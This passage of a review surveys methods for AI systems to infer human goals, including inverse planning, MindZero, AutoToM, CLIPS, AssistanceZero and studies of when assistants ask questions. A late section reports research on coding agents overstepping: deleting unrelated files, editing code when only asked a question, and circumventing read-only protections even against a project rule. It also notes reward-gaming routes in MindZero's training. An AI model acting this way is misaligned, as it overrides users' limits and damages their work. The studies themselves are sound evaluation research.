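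Across five sizes of Qwen2.5 model and four tests, training with rules gave an average accuracy of 74.2%, compared with 67.0% for free reasoning. But the average gain was about 11 or 12 points on Hi-ToM and ToMi, where Zhong and colleagues found shortcuts, and only about 2 points on OpenToM, where they found none. Short rules may help a model learn shortcuts as well as reason about people. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their training rewards a correct answer even if the rule before it is false or doesn't affect the answer. They also gave the rules to another model, GPT-4o-mini. Rules from the two smallest models made its answers worse, but rules from models with at least 3 billion parameters improved them in all but one case. The larger models' rules therefore probably contained useful information about the stories.

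## Training a language model to do the inverse planner's work

The training methods at the end of the last section needed a correct answer for every question, and recordings of people at home don't include these answers. An inverse planner doesn't need them because it judges a goal by how well it explains the person's actions. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses this standard to train language models. A model proposes goals and earns a higher reward when those goals make the observed actions likely. After training, it names the goals directly, without planning for each one. Lake and colleagues recommended this approach, called amortized inference, in 2016.

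### A reward without a right answer

At each moment, the model receives a description or picture of the scene and a record of what the person has done so far. It returns a short list of possible goals, each with a probability q. In the household tests the list has ten goals, and one of them might be to put two plates and two forks on the kitchen table. Another program then estimates how likely the person's actions would be under each goal, and how plausible the goal was beforehand. The product of these two numbers is what an inverse planner computes for every goal. The reward is

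reward = Σ q × log(likelihood × prior) − Σ q × log q

where Σ means the sum over the goals on the list. The first sum is higher when the model gives more probability to goals that explain the actions well. The rest of the formula is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is higher when they are more evenly spread.

Suppose the list has two goals, and likelihood × prior is 0.20 for the first and 0.05 for the second.

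| Probability of first goal | Probability of second goal | Reward | Reward without entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1.609 | −1.609 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −1.386 | −1.887 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.609 | −2.303 |

The model gets the highest reward by assigning the two goals probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, which are in the same proportion as 0.20 and 0.05. Bayes' rule gives the same probabilities. Without the entropy term, the model would get the highest reward by assigning the first goal a probability of 1, even though the second is a real possibility.

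The model can also raise its reward by finding better goals. The highest possible reward for a given list is the logarithm of the sum of the products, which here is log 0.25. If the model replaced the second goal with one whose product was 0.15, it could get log 0.35, or −1.050. However, the formula assumes that the goals on the list are all different. A model that listed the first goal twice could get log 0.40, or −0.916, with only one distinct goal. The household prompt includes an instruction to list diverse goals, but the formula doesn't penalize repeats.

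During training, the model writes 32 responses to each prompt, and responses with higher rewards become more likely. With ten goals in each response, the scoring program may have to score 320 goals for a single moment. The slow part of inverse planning still happens, but during training, before anyone uses the system.

### The judge

In the grid world, a planner estimates the likelihoods and every goal has the same prior. In the household, Zhang and colleagues estimated both the likelihoods and the priors with Qwen3-235B, a language model with 235 billion parameters, about 60 times as many as the smaller Qwen model they trained. The household version therefore contains no hand-written account of how people act. It keeps only the explicit approach's separation of likelihood from prior and its rule for combining them.

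Training rewards a model for agreeing with the judge, even when the judge is wrong. If the judge assumes that people pursue their goals directly, the trained model will misread a forgetful person's goals much as an inverse planner with that assumption would. The true goals are available in the simulator, but training never uses them, so it can't correct this mistake.

### How much faster the person finishes

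In the grid world, a simulated person tries to put two of eight coloured objects next to each other, which gives 28 possible pairs. A helper tries to work out which pair it is and assist. In the household, the simulated person sets the table, loads the fridge, prepares food or loads the dishwasher, and the helper brings objects that it expects the person to need. The researchers measured

speedup = time without help / time with help − 1

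so a speedup of 25% means that the task takes 20% less time. The table gives speedups in percent. The small models in the grid world process images, while the household models work from text.

| Observer | Grid world | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Random goal | 0.0 | −2.2 |
| 4-billion-parameter model, before training | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| The same model trained with MindZero | 23.0 | 19.1 |
| 8-billion-parameter model, before training | −0.1 | 1.7 |
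| The same model trained with MindZero | 24.5 | 17.4 |
| Qwen model with 235 billion parameters | 1.0 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0 | 9.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.0 | 17.7 |

The large models inferred more than their zeros in the grid world suggest. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash kept changing their predictions, so the helper kept changing direction and picked nothing up before the task ended. The researchers also told only the MindZero models that the person always fetches the nearer object first.

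The large models may also have had trouble reading the pictures, and a model that can't tell where the person is standing will fail to infer their goal however well it reasons. On separate two-choice questions about the same kind of grid, GPT-5.2 was right 50.7% of the time, about the same as guessing. Gemini-3-Flash scored 68.0%, Gemini-3-Pro 83.7%, and both trained models over 90%.

The household comparison is fairer because every model worked from text. Qwen3-235B gave a speedup of 12.3% when it proposed goals itself, but a small model trained on Qwen's judgments reached 19.1%. This is good evidence that a language model can contain more information about how goals and actions fit together than it uses when asked for goals directly. The small model beat Gemini-3-Flash by only 1.4 points in a test with 16 episodes, which could easily be chance.

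All the large models ran without extended thinking because the helper has to act in real time. The results therefore don't show how well these models can infer goals when they have longer to reason. Extended thinking raised GPT-5.2's score by 8.5 points on a set of household questions but made no difference on the grid questions. OpenAI has also released several models since GPT-5.2.

The small models needed only 20 episodes of household data, containing 968 moments. But the test was close to the training. It used the same four kinds of task, and the appendix lists one of the two test apartments among the training apartments, although the researchers describe the test apartments as different. The prompt also limited the models to five kinds of task, 11 kinds of object and five places to put them.

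Llama-3.2-3B hardly improved on the household tasks, with a speedup of only 4.3%. It couldn't write goals in the required format, so the researchers first trained it on answers from a larger Llama model that had not been through MindZero training. It learned the format, but the researchers think it also learned to give equally poor answers.

### Twelve people in a simulated apartment

Twelve students at Johns Hopkins University then took the place of the simulated person and completed four household tasks on a computer. Their average speedup was 2.6% with the untrained 4-billion-parameter model, 19.7% with the same model after MindZero training, and 23.4% with Gemini-3-Flash.

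The difference between the last two was not statistically significant (p = 0.24), but this is weak evidence that they are equally good. The comparison appears to use only four data points, because the published standard errors and p-value match a calculation with one per task. A test that small could have missed a substantial difference. Gemini-3-Flash did better on three of the four tasks.

The benefit of training is clearer, because the trained model helped more than the untrained one on every task. The untrained model slowed people down on two of the tasks. On one of those, people took an average of 58 steps with its help and 47 alone.

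### Which parts of the reward matter

Zhang and colleagues retrained the best household model with parts of the method missing.

| Version | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Full method | 19.1% |
| No prior | 17.0% |
| One goal instead of ten | 10.3% |
| No entropy term | 5.2% |

The prior is meant to prevent an easy way of cheating, which is to propose a goal that includes every object in the apartment. Any goal that involves an apple explains why somebody picks up an apple, so a goal that involves everything explains almost any action. The judge can give such a goal a low prior, as it does with putting an apple in the dishwasher. But removing the prior lowered performance by only 2.1 points, so the cheating can't have done much damage here.

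Uncertainty mattered much more. A model that proposes only one goal commits the helper to it early, when the person's first actions fit several. Without the entropy term, the model can propose ten goals, but training strongly favors putting all the probability on one of them. GPT-5.4 made a similar mistake in Gusmão and colleagues' tests, without any such training. Oddly, removing the entropy term did more harm than allowing only one goal, though both push the model to commit to a single goal. With so few test episodes, part of that difference may be chance.

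### AutoToM: Bayes' rule at the moment of use

Several of the same researchers had earlier kept the explicit calculation and used a language model to carry it out. In *AutoToM*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) had the language model write a new agent model for each question. CLIPS, an assistant described in a later section, also runs an inverse planner while it helps.

AutoToM starts with the person's latest action and as few hidden variables as possible, such as a goal or a belief. The language model suggests a few values for each variable and estimates the probabilities that connect them, such as how likely this action is given that belief and goal. The program combines these estimates using Bayes' rule. It then scores the agent model:

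utility = −entropy of the answer − α × number of hidden variables

The constant α sets the penalty for complexity. An answer split evenly between two options has an entropy of 0.693, and one split 90 to 10 has an entropy of 0.325. AutoToM will therefore add a variable that shifts the split from even to 90 to 10 if the penalty for adding it is less than the difference, 0.368. When no variable helps enough, the program includes an earlier action and tries again.

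In one example, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop, and then a monkey damages them without her noticing. The question is whether she believes they are fresh. The first agent model covers the roses, what she sees and what she believes, but leaves the answer uncertain. She is also making a bouquet with these roses, which is further evidence that she believes they are fresh, because she would be unlikely to use roses she thought were ruined.

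The utility rewards confidence whether or not the answer is correct. When the evidence really is ambiguous, AutoToM may keep adding variables until one produces a firm answer. A later version of the paper, *AutoToM* (Zhang, 2025), reports that the method's confidence resembles people's, which would make this less of a problem.

The clearest test of AutoToM for goal inference is MMToM-QA, a set of 600 two-choice questions about videos and descriptions of a person looking for something in an apartment. For example, Mary leaves the bedroom and walks towards the kitchen. If she wants a dish bowl, does she think there is one in the kitchen? Other questions are about what the person is looking for. Zhong and colleagues looked for shortcuts in this test and found none.

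The table gives the percentage of correct answers without extended thinking. The GPT-4o figures come from the first AutoToM study, and the others come from the MindZero study, which reran AutoToM with newer models.

| Language model | Alone | With AutoToM | Trained with MindZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 34.8 | 51.0 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.8 | 54.7 | 72.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.3 | 54.0 | 76.2 |
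| Qwen3-235B | 54.5 | 67.5 | – |
| GPT-4o | 44.0 | 75.5 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0 | 76.5 | – |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 67.2 | 80.2 | – |

AutoToM improved every language model in the table. With GPT-4o, its score was within about four points of that of a version whose agent model the researchers had specified by hand (79.8%), so letting the program choose the variables lowered the score only slightly. In a separate check, a version that always used a POMDP, the model behind the food-truck experiment, did well on MMToM-QA but poorly on other kinds of question.

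The three small models still scored only 51 to 55% with AutoToM, where guessing would get 50%. One reason is that the program sometimes couldn't read their output and had to treat the options as equally likely. MindZero suits small models better and takes less computation. Qwen3-4B needed about 14 times as much computation with AutoToM as after MindZero training. When the underlying model is the same, MindZero is more accurate than all the methods that do extra inference for each question. Zhang and colleagues describe it as more accurate than all of them in general, but AutoToM with Gemini-3-Flash has the highest score in the table.

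Explicit inference can also make answers less accurate. On the grid-world questions, Gemini-3-Flash scored 68.0% from the pictures alone but 47.0% when AutoToM worked from a written description of the same grids.

### A teacher that is often wrong

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) wrote an exact Bayesian observer for a simple task and trained language models to imitate it. They then tested the models on tasks for which nobody had written an observer.

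The simple task is recommending flights. A simulated user sees three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The assistant recommends one, then learns which one the user wanted. This happens five times with the same user. The user has a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each feature, where a negative weight means that less is better. Excluding the user whose weights are all 0, there are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users.

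The Bayesian observer starts with all 624 possible users equally likely and rules out those who would have chosen differently. Suppose, on a scale from 0 to 1, one flight has a price of 0.1 and a duration of 0.9, and another has a price of 0.8 and a duration of 0.2. A user with weights of −1 for price and −0.5 for duration scores the flights −0.55 and −0.90 and takes the cheap one. A user with the weights swapped scores them −0.95 and −0.60 and takes the fast one. If the observer sees someone take the fast flight, it therefore rules out the first user.

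After five rounds, this observer predicted 81% of the user's choices among new flights. Gemini 1.5 Pro predicted 51%, human participants predicted 47%, and guessing would give 33%. Most language models hardly improved after the first round. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* explains that untrained models often rely on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

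The researchers trained two versions of each of three small language models. One version learned from an assistant that always recommended the right flight, and the other learned from the Bayesian observer, including its mistakes. Each cell in the table gives final accuracy in percent before training, after training on right answers, and after training on the Bayesian observer's answers.

| Model | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
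|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37, 61, 76 | 37, 53, 66 | 54, 61, 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38, 62, 75 | 41, 56, 65 | 59, 63, 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37, 53, 68 | 36, 48, 59 | 43, 66, 69 |

The Bayesian observer was the better teacher every time. This makes sense because the right answer in the early rounds depends on preferences the user hasn't yet revealed, so the most a model can learn to infer from the evidence is the best guess.

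None of the models had trained on hotels or shopping. Hotels have the same structure as flights, with four features and a weight for each, so success there shows only modest generalization. Shopping is a better test because it involves real products with long descriptions, and a user might want, for example, a machine-washable shirt in size XL. Qiu and colleagues consider this task too open-ended for an exact Bayesian observer. Other models that trained directly on shopping still did better than these models.

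Training on the Bayesian observer can make a model good at using someone's preferences without making it able to report them. After each round, the researchers asked the trained models to rate the user's preferences on a scale of 1 to 5 and calculated which flight those ratings implied. That flight matched the model's own recommendation 81% of the time for Gemma and Llama, but only 35% of the time for Qwen. Qwen's own recommendations were right 68% of the time, but recommendations based on its ratings were right only 36% of the time, which is little better than guessing.

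The last test used the choices of 500 people. The trained models beat the Bayesian observer because people don't always choose in line with the preferences they state. The observer's likelihoods are all 0 or 1, so a single inconsistent choice permanently rules out a person's real preferences. A Bayesian observer that treated people as noisily rational would avoid this problem. The untrained models also did well from the start, because most people prefer cheap flights, but these models didn't adapt to individuals.

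### When is the structure needed?

AutoToM applies Bayes' rule whenever it answers a question, while MindZero and Bayesian teaching use it mainly during training. On familiar tasks, a network trained this way seems able to do without the calculation. Llama-3.2-3B answered 77.8% of the MMToM-QA questions after MindZero training, less than three points below the best AutoToM score. But Mann's networks also matched an inverse planner on familiar problems and fell behind it on unfamiliar ones, and the MindZero tests contain little that is unfamiliar. The household helper also still uses a particle filter, as SIPS does, to track goals over time, and a separate planner to choose how to help.

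The case for structure during training is stronger. Qiu and colleagues kept the network, the users and the number of examples the same and changed only the teacher. Training the network to imitate the Bayesian observer instead of the right answers added 13 to 15 points on flights, 9 to 13 on hotels and 3 to 12 on shopping. The advantage shrank as the task became less like the training task, but it didn't disappear.

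No equivalent comparison exists for MindZero, although one would be easy to make because the simulator records the true goals. Zhong and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, which unlike MindZero was trained on correct answers, reached 83.3% on MMToM questions. The two studies started from different models, so this is only a rough indication that labels are still useful where they exist.

Botvinick and colleagues' objection to writing a model for every domain applies less to these methods. Qiu and colleagues wrote a model only for flights, and the networks kept some of its benefit on shopping tasks. The MindZero researchers used a language model as their source of knowledge about kitchens.

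Better language models may need less of this help. AutoToM added 31.5 points to GPT-4o's score on MMToM-QA but 11.5 to GPT-5.2's. Its lead over GPT-5.2 using extended thinking was 3.0 points. Without any special training, Gemini-3-Flash did about as well as the MindZero models in the simulated apartment. We would expect this pattern from Sutton's argument. But progress has been uneven. AutoToM still added 13 points to Gemini-3-Flash's score, and Gemini-3-Pro scored lower than Gemini-3-Flash when both answered alone. Tenenbaum, who helped develop inverse planning, argues in *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026) that there is far more to intelligence than language, and he favours combining language with probabilistic programs and Bayesian models.

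Training the largest models this way would be harder than training the small ones, because there is no much larger model to evaluate their proposals. A planner can evaluate proposals in a grid world, but writing one for ordinary life is the problem that Botvinick and colleagues described. A large model could perhaps evaluate its own proposals instead. The AutoToM results give some reason to think this would work, because combining a language model's own probability estimates by Bayes' rule usually led to better answers than asking the model directly.

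## Assistants that act on the goal they infer

An assistant that acts on the goal it infers must identify the most likely goal and estimate its probability. Suppose an assistant watches the agent in the corridor and can prepare one of the two ends before the agent arrives. Helping with the right goal is worth 10, and helping with the wrong one is worth −20 because somebody has to undo the work. The assistant can also ask the agent, which always reveals the goal but is worth only 8 because it interrupts the agent.

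If the probability of A is p, preparing A is worth, on average,

10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20

This is more than 8 only if p is above 28/30, or 93.3%. The table uses the corridor's probabilities with β = 1 and equal priors.

| Steps towards A | Probability of A | Value of acting | Value of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −5.0 | 8 | Ask |
| 1 | 88.1% | 6.4 | 8 | Ask |
| 2 | 98.2% | 9.5 | 8 | Act |

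A is the top-ranked goal after one step and after two, so a score that only counts correct top guesses can't show which assistant asks when it should. That depends on calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the statements prove true. Suppose a badly calibrated assistant reports 98% after one step. It calculates an expected value of 9.4 for acting, so it acts, but the actual average is 6.4, which is 1.6 less than if it had asked. In 100 such cases, it prepares the wrong end about 12 times.

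Too little confidence does less harm than too much. An assistant that asks unnecessarily loses at most 2, while one that acts when the two goals are equally likely loses 13. The threshold also depends on the stakes. If helping with the wrong goal means deleting somebody's files and is worth −200, acting is better than asking only when the assistant is more than 99.0% confident of the goal, and two steps are not enough to reach that level.

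The assistant could also wait. After one step, there is a 79% chance that the agent's next step is also towards A, in which case acting is worth 9.5. Otherwise the agent turns back, and asking is worth 8. Waiting is therefore worth 9.15 on average, which is better than asking if the delay reduces the value by less than 1.15.

None of this helps if the true goal is missing from the list. The observer that was 99.94% sure of A while the agent walked on to C would expect acting to yield almost 10, but it would yield −20. If the list also includes "some other goal", the observer's confidence in A falls to 85.4% when the agent is two steps past A, which is low enough for the observer to ask instead of acting.

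### Working out which red key

People often give short instructions and expect the listener to fill in the rest. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) introduced CLIPS, an assistant for such cases. In one of the paper's mazes, a person says "Can you pass me the red key?" when there are three red keys.

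CLIPS assumes that the person has a joint plan, which covers what both of them should do. The person carries out their own part and puts some of the plan into words. For each possible goal, CLIPS works out a joint plan using the noisy-rationality rule. It picks out the important actions in the plan, such as fetching a key or unlocking a door, and treats small sets of them as commands the person might have in mind. A language model then estimates how likely someone with each command in mind would be to say these words. CLIPS combines this with the person's movements:

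P(goal, plan | movements, words) ∝ P(goal) × P(plan | goal) × P(movements | plan) × P(words | plan)

CLIPS gives little weight to a red key that plays no part in a sensible plan, even if the key matches the words of the instruction. It can also go beyond the instruction by fetching two red keys when a person asks for one but needs both to reach the red gem.

The formula counts only the person's movements as evidence. If CLIPS also treated its own behaviour as part of the person's plan, it could stand still and then infer from this that the person wanted something that required no help.

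To choose an action, CLIPS averages the remaining cost over all the possible goals, weighted by their probabilities, so it doesn't have to settle on one goal. When it is asked to unlock a red door and there are two red doors, it unlocks the one that leads to both the blue and the green gem.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 maze problems with four gems each and on 25 problems in a simulated household. In one household problem, the person puts three plates on the table and asks for "the forks and knives", and CLIPS has to infer that three of each are needed. For the maze problems, one hundred people also chose which gems were likely to be the goal and the best way to help.

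| Observer in the maze | Probability of the true goal | Precision of chosen help | Correlation with people: goals | Correlation with people: help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | – | – |
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| CLIPS, words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| CLIPS, movements only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

CLIPS gave the true goal about 2.5 times as much probability as GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that processes images and text. GPT-4V barely did better than guessing among the four gems, which would give 0.25. But GPT-4V dates from 2023, and it had to read the maze from a picture of the final moment, while CLIPS had an exact map and a planner. GPT-4V may have failed more because of weak vision and planning than because it misunderstood the instructions. The language models inside CLIPS were weaker than GPT-4V, though,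 so CLIPS's success must come largely from the rest of the system.

CLIPS can't ask questions, although it produces the probabilities that the act-or-ask calculation uses. It chooses each action as if the goal will be known afterwards, so it assigns no value to finding out more.

### Newer models, and a robot with a partner

A more recent study, *CEMIR vs. FISER* (Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues, 2026), tested models up to OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) on 400 text episodes in which a person does some housework and then makes a vague request. One method prompted the models to infer the person's goal before choosing an action. The other added generated descriptions and pictures of each step. The two methods did not differ significantly in any of 16 comparisons, and results depended mainly on how capable the model was and how ambiguous the request was. The study did not test an inverse planner,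 so it can't show whether CLIPS would still be ahead. The paper also describes an earlier system, Tomcat, that matched human participants at interpreting incomplete instructions by prompting a language model with worked examples, so GPT-4V's score is a poor guide to what language models can do with such requests.

In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) used a language model as the planner in inverse planning. A person and a robot build a structure from coloured pieces. Each has a drawing of how it should look from one side, and neither can see the other's drawing. For each of four drawings the person might have, the language model predicts what someone with that drawing would do, then compares the prediction with what the person did. A hand-written program checks that the robot's moves are physically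 possible.

Five graduate students worked with three versions of the robot. They finished every task with the first two versions, averaging 5.2 steps with goal inference and 6.4 without it. The third version used a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Four of the five students gave up on it in frustration, so its average of 10.2 steps isn't the number needed to finish a task. The 1.2-step difference between the first two versions is weak evidence for goal inference, because only five people took part and the robot updated its probabilities only twice per task.

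The simulations show why the learned policy frustrated people. Two learned policies paired together succeeded in all ten trials, taking five steps on average, but a learned policy paired with a language-model planner failed every time. The policies had trained only with each other and may have learned habits that no other partner shares. Two language-model planners paired together succeeded in only 60% of trials and took 12 steps on average, so the students were probably responsible for much of the speed they achieved with the language-model robots.

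### A building assistant that learns to infer the house

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a far larger goal space than four drawings. It trains an assistant for Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks, and the goal could be any of about 10⁴⁰⁰ structures. The paper treats the task as an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant earn the same reward but only the person knows what earns it. Each correct change to the building earns 1 and each wrong change loses 1, so placing a block raises the expected reward whenever the assistant is more than 50% sure the block is correct.

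AssistanceZero trains a single network to predict which block belongs in each place, what the person will do next, which action the assistant should take and how much reward is still to come. The rules of the game, the reward and the search procedure are hand-written. The search uses the network's predictions to try out sequences of actions, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero does in chess and Go. The network trains with simulated builders whose intended houses are known, so it can learn to infer goals by comparing its predictions with the correct houses. The tests used different houses.

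Separating prediction from action made a large difference. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, had to learn both from the reward alone, and its best version built only 7% of the house. AssistanceZero built 27% and reduced the simulated builder's actions from 200 to 158. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that PPO learned to build almost nothing because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. AssistanceZero did just as well when they switched off its search after training.

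The assistant still needed a model of people to train with, so the researchers compared several. They recorded 18 building sessions by five people and measured each model's error in predicting their actions. The table shows this error for people building alone, and the share of the house each model finished by itself in ten minutes.

| Simulated builder | Prediction error | House finished |
|---|---|---|
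| Pursues the reward, trained with PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| Pursues the reward, trained with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitates people | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitates people and plans ahead | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The builders that only pursued the reward were far too efficient. An inverse planner risks the same kind of misspecification when it assumes near-perfect planning. The imitators predicted single actions well, but their small errors built up. Combining imitation with planning gave the most realistic builders and, overall, the best assistants.

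Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained by imitation. One learned to predict the builder's next action from 10,000 simulated sessions and acted only when confident, like a program that autocompletes code. The other started from this model and also learned to copy an expert human helper. With simulated builders, these two built 2% and 3% of the house, while AssistanceZero built 26%. Real players rated helpfulness out of 5, giving 1.7 to the assistant that copied the expert, 3.1 to AssistanceZero and 4.0 to the expert. The players also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

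This is good evidence that predicting what a person will do is different from helping them. It is weaker evidence against imitation in general, because only half of the 18 recorded sessions included a helper to copy. The researchers did not test an assistant trained on human feedback, the usual next stage in training chatbots. They thought this would be hard because a rater can't easily judge whether one step left was more useful than one step up.

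Players particularly liked how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player broke a block or two, it removed the other extra blocks, because the player's action had changed its prediction of the house. Whether uncertainty about the goal would make a more powerful system accept correction is a separate question, covered in the next section.

### Do language-model assistants ask?

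AssistanceZero can only move, place blocks and break them. Language models can ask the user questions, but they differ greatly in how often they do. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, a 2026 study of long tasks, gave models office tasks with missing information and a tool for questioning the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where GPT-5.2 asked, its first question came on average 43% of the way through the work, compared with 50% for Claude. By then an assistant may already have done a lot of work based on a wrong assumption.

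Whether asking the user helps depends on the questions. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that models that decide for themselves when to ask often miss necessary questions when writing code, while an earlier method that compares several draft programs asks many unnecessary ones. Training can help models choose better questions. The model in *Asking What Matters* (2026) matched GPT-5's success rate of 36.8% on software tasks while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

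Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, measured how much asking clarifying questions can help. They based 100 tasks on freelance software jobs that had each paid at least $4,000, and left important requirements out of the initial request. They instructed the models to clarify the missing details with a simulated client before writing any code. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the finished software passed every test.

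| Model | No questions | After asking the client | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | 49 | 75 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 | 39 | 71 |

The benefit is large, but the comparison probably overstates it for everyday work. The tests require details such as how to start the program and the format of its output. A model can't be expected to guess these, and a real client could correct them later. The gap between the last two columns shows that both models also failed to get or use much of what the client knew. GPT-6 Astra, the best of nine models, passed 67% of the tasks after asking.

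The act-or-ask calculation assumed that once the user answers a question, the assistant knows what the user wants. Li and colleagues checked this by questioning the models about the requirements afterwards. Depending on the model, the models still gave wrong answers about 2.8 to 6.4% of the requirements that were initially missing but that the client had fully explained.

These results come from tests. In ordinary use, Anthropic found that its coding assistant, Claude Code, pauses to ask questions during complex tasks more often than people interrupt it, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. This finding doesn't show how many necessary questions Claude Code fails to ask.

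### Doing more than was asked

An assistant can also infer the goal correctly and still take steps the person would have forbidden. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tested this with harmless requests that didn't require such steps, for example deleting unrelated files. Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, but it overstepped in 17.1% of the same scenarios when the researchers removed only that statement. Removing the statement raised the rate by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points for every underlying model they compared. An assistant's compliance with stated limits is therefore poor evidence that it can infer limits when the prompt omits them.

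*SNARE* (2026) found overstepping in 19.5% of 10,000 runs across 20 combinations of coding agent and model. Its scenarios were designed to elicit overstepping, so the figure does not estimate how often agents overstep in normal use.

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) started from more natural situations. They took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one partway through, and had a language model play the user from there. In one test, the simulated user only asked questions, such as why something was slow. Kimi K3 changed files anyway in 31 of 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6.

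Those counts came from an automated judge, and a human reviewer was more lenient. The reviewer did not object to edits that affected only comments or documents, and by that standard only about 55% of the judge's detections were correct. This estimate comes from just ten sessions, but it suggests that the number of serious cases is well below the judge's counts. Average overreach across all the tests was also low, between 1.4 and 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 10.

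In one case, a user asked Kimi K3 whether there was a better way to keep some builds separate. Its written reasoning included both the possibility that the user might want an explanation and the possibility that they might be inviting a solution. The model then edited the file. Both readings were reasonable, and an explanation that ended with an offer to make the change would have served either one.

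In another test, the assistant had to edit a file that turned out to be read-only. Each of the three models tried to get around the protection in 87 to 94% of sessions. A person might do the same if the protection looked like a mistake, so Lim and Neo repeated the test with a project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. With the rule in place, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never tried to get around the protection, but Kimi K3 still did in 13 of 100 sessions.

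An explicit agent model wouldn't prevent this kind of error by itself. CLIPS minimizes the expected cost of reaching the goal, so it would avoid opening a private door only if its designers had given that action a cost. The designers would have to anticipate the person's objection, or the assistant would have to infer it from the person's behaviour, as it infers the goal. The problem didn't arise for MindZero's household helper, because its tests measured only how quickly the person finished.

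## What each approach offers for alignment

Alignment means making AI systems reliably act in accordance with the values of the people they serve or affect. Accurate goal inference is only part of this, because an assistant that correctly infers someone's goals may still resist correction or use the information against them. Proponents of explicit models argue that systems built on them are easier to inspect and less likely to resist correction. The main argument for trained networks is that they can cover a much wider range of human goals.

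### Why did the assistant choose this goal?

If the inverse planner in the corridor example gives A a probability of 98.2%, an engineer can see that A and B started with equal priors, that two steps account for the whole increase, and that C isn't on the list of possible goals. The engineer can then add C and run the calculation again.

In *Research Statement*, Tan (the Zhi-Xuan who led the work on SIPS and CLIPS) makes a broader case for systems of this kind. Tan argues that an assistant like CLIPS can give instructions a well-defined meaning, construct plans with guarantees of correctness, and remain appropriately unsure about the user's goals. However, the guarantees cover only the plan, so the assistant could still construct a provably correct plan for a goal the user doesn't have.

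CLIPS also uses a language model to estimate how likely someone with a given plan is to say certain words. Suppose the agent in the corridor takes one step towards A, which gives A a probability of 88.1%, and then makes a remark. The language model wrongly rates the remark as 15 times as likely to come from someone heading for B, so the probability of A falls to 33%. An engineer can see that the remark caused the drop and can test the language model on similar sentences, but can't tell from the calculation why the language model produced that number.

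The explicit layer inherits the network's errors but makes them easier to locate. This advantage shrinks as the network estimates more of the probabilities. In MindZero's household version, a language model estimated both the likelihoods and the priors, and the trained helper named goals without showing a calculation.

### Reading and editing a chatbot's picture of its user

Researchers can also partly interpret trained networks. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for information about the user in the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot model from Meta. Activations are the numbers a network computes while it processes text. The researchers had language models write thousands of conversations in which the user had a known age group, gender, education level or socioeconomic status. They then trained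 linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to recover these attributes from the activations.

The researchers also trained a second set of probes for editing. Adding a multiple of such a probe's weights to the activations pushes the chatbot towards treating the user as, say, older or less educated. For each attribute, the researchers asked 30 questions, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, and generated answers under two opposite edits. They counted an edit as successful if GPT-4 could tell which answer came from which edit. Guessing would be right half the time.

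| Attribute | Accuracy of reading | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 97% |

One edit revealed an unexpected bias. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

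Nineteen people then used the chatbot with a dashboard that showed what it had inferred about them. After six turns of conversation, the dashboard was right about their age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, it was right more often about men (70.4%) than about women (58.6%). Some of its mistakes were still informative. One man saw that the dashboard classified him as female, which explained why the chatbot kept suggesting dresses. Although the probe misclassified him, it apparently reflected how the chatbot was treating him, which is what an inspector needs to know.

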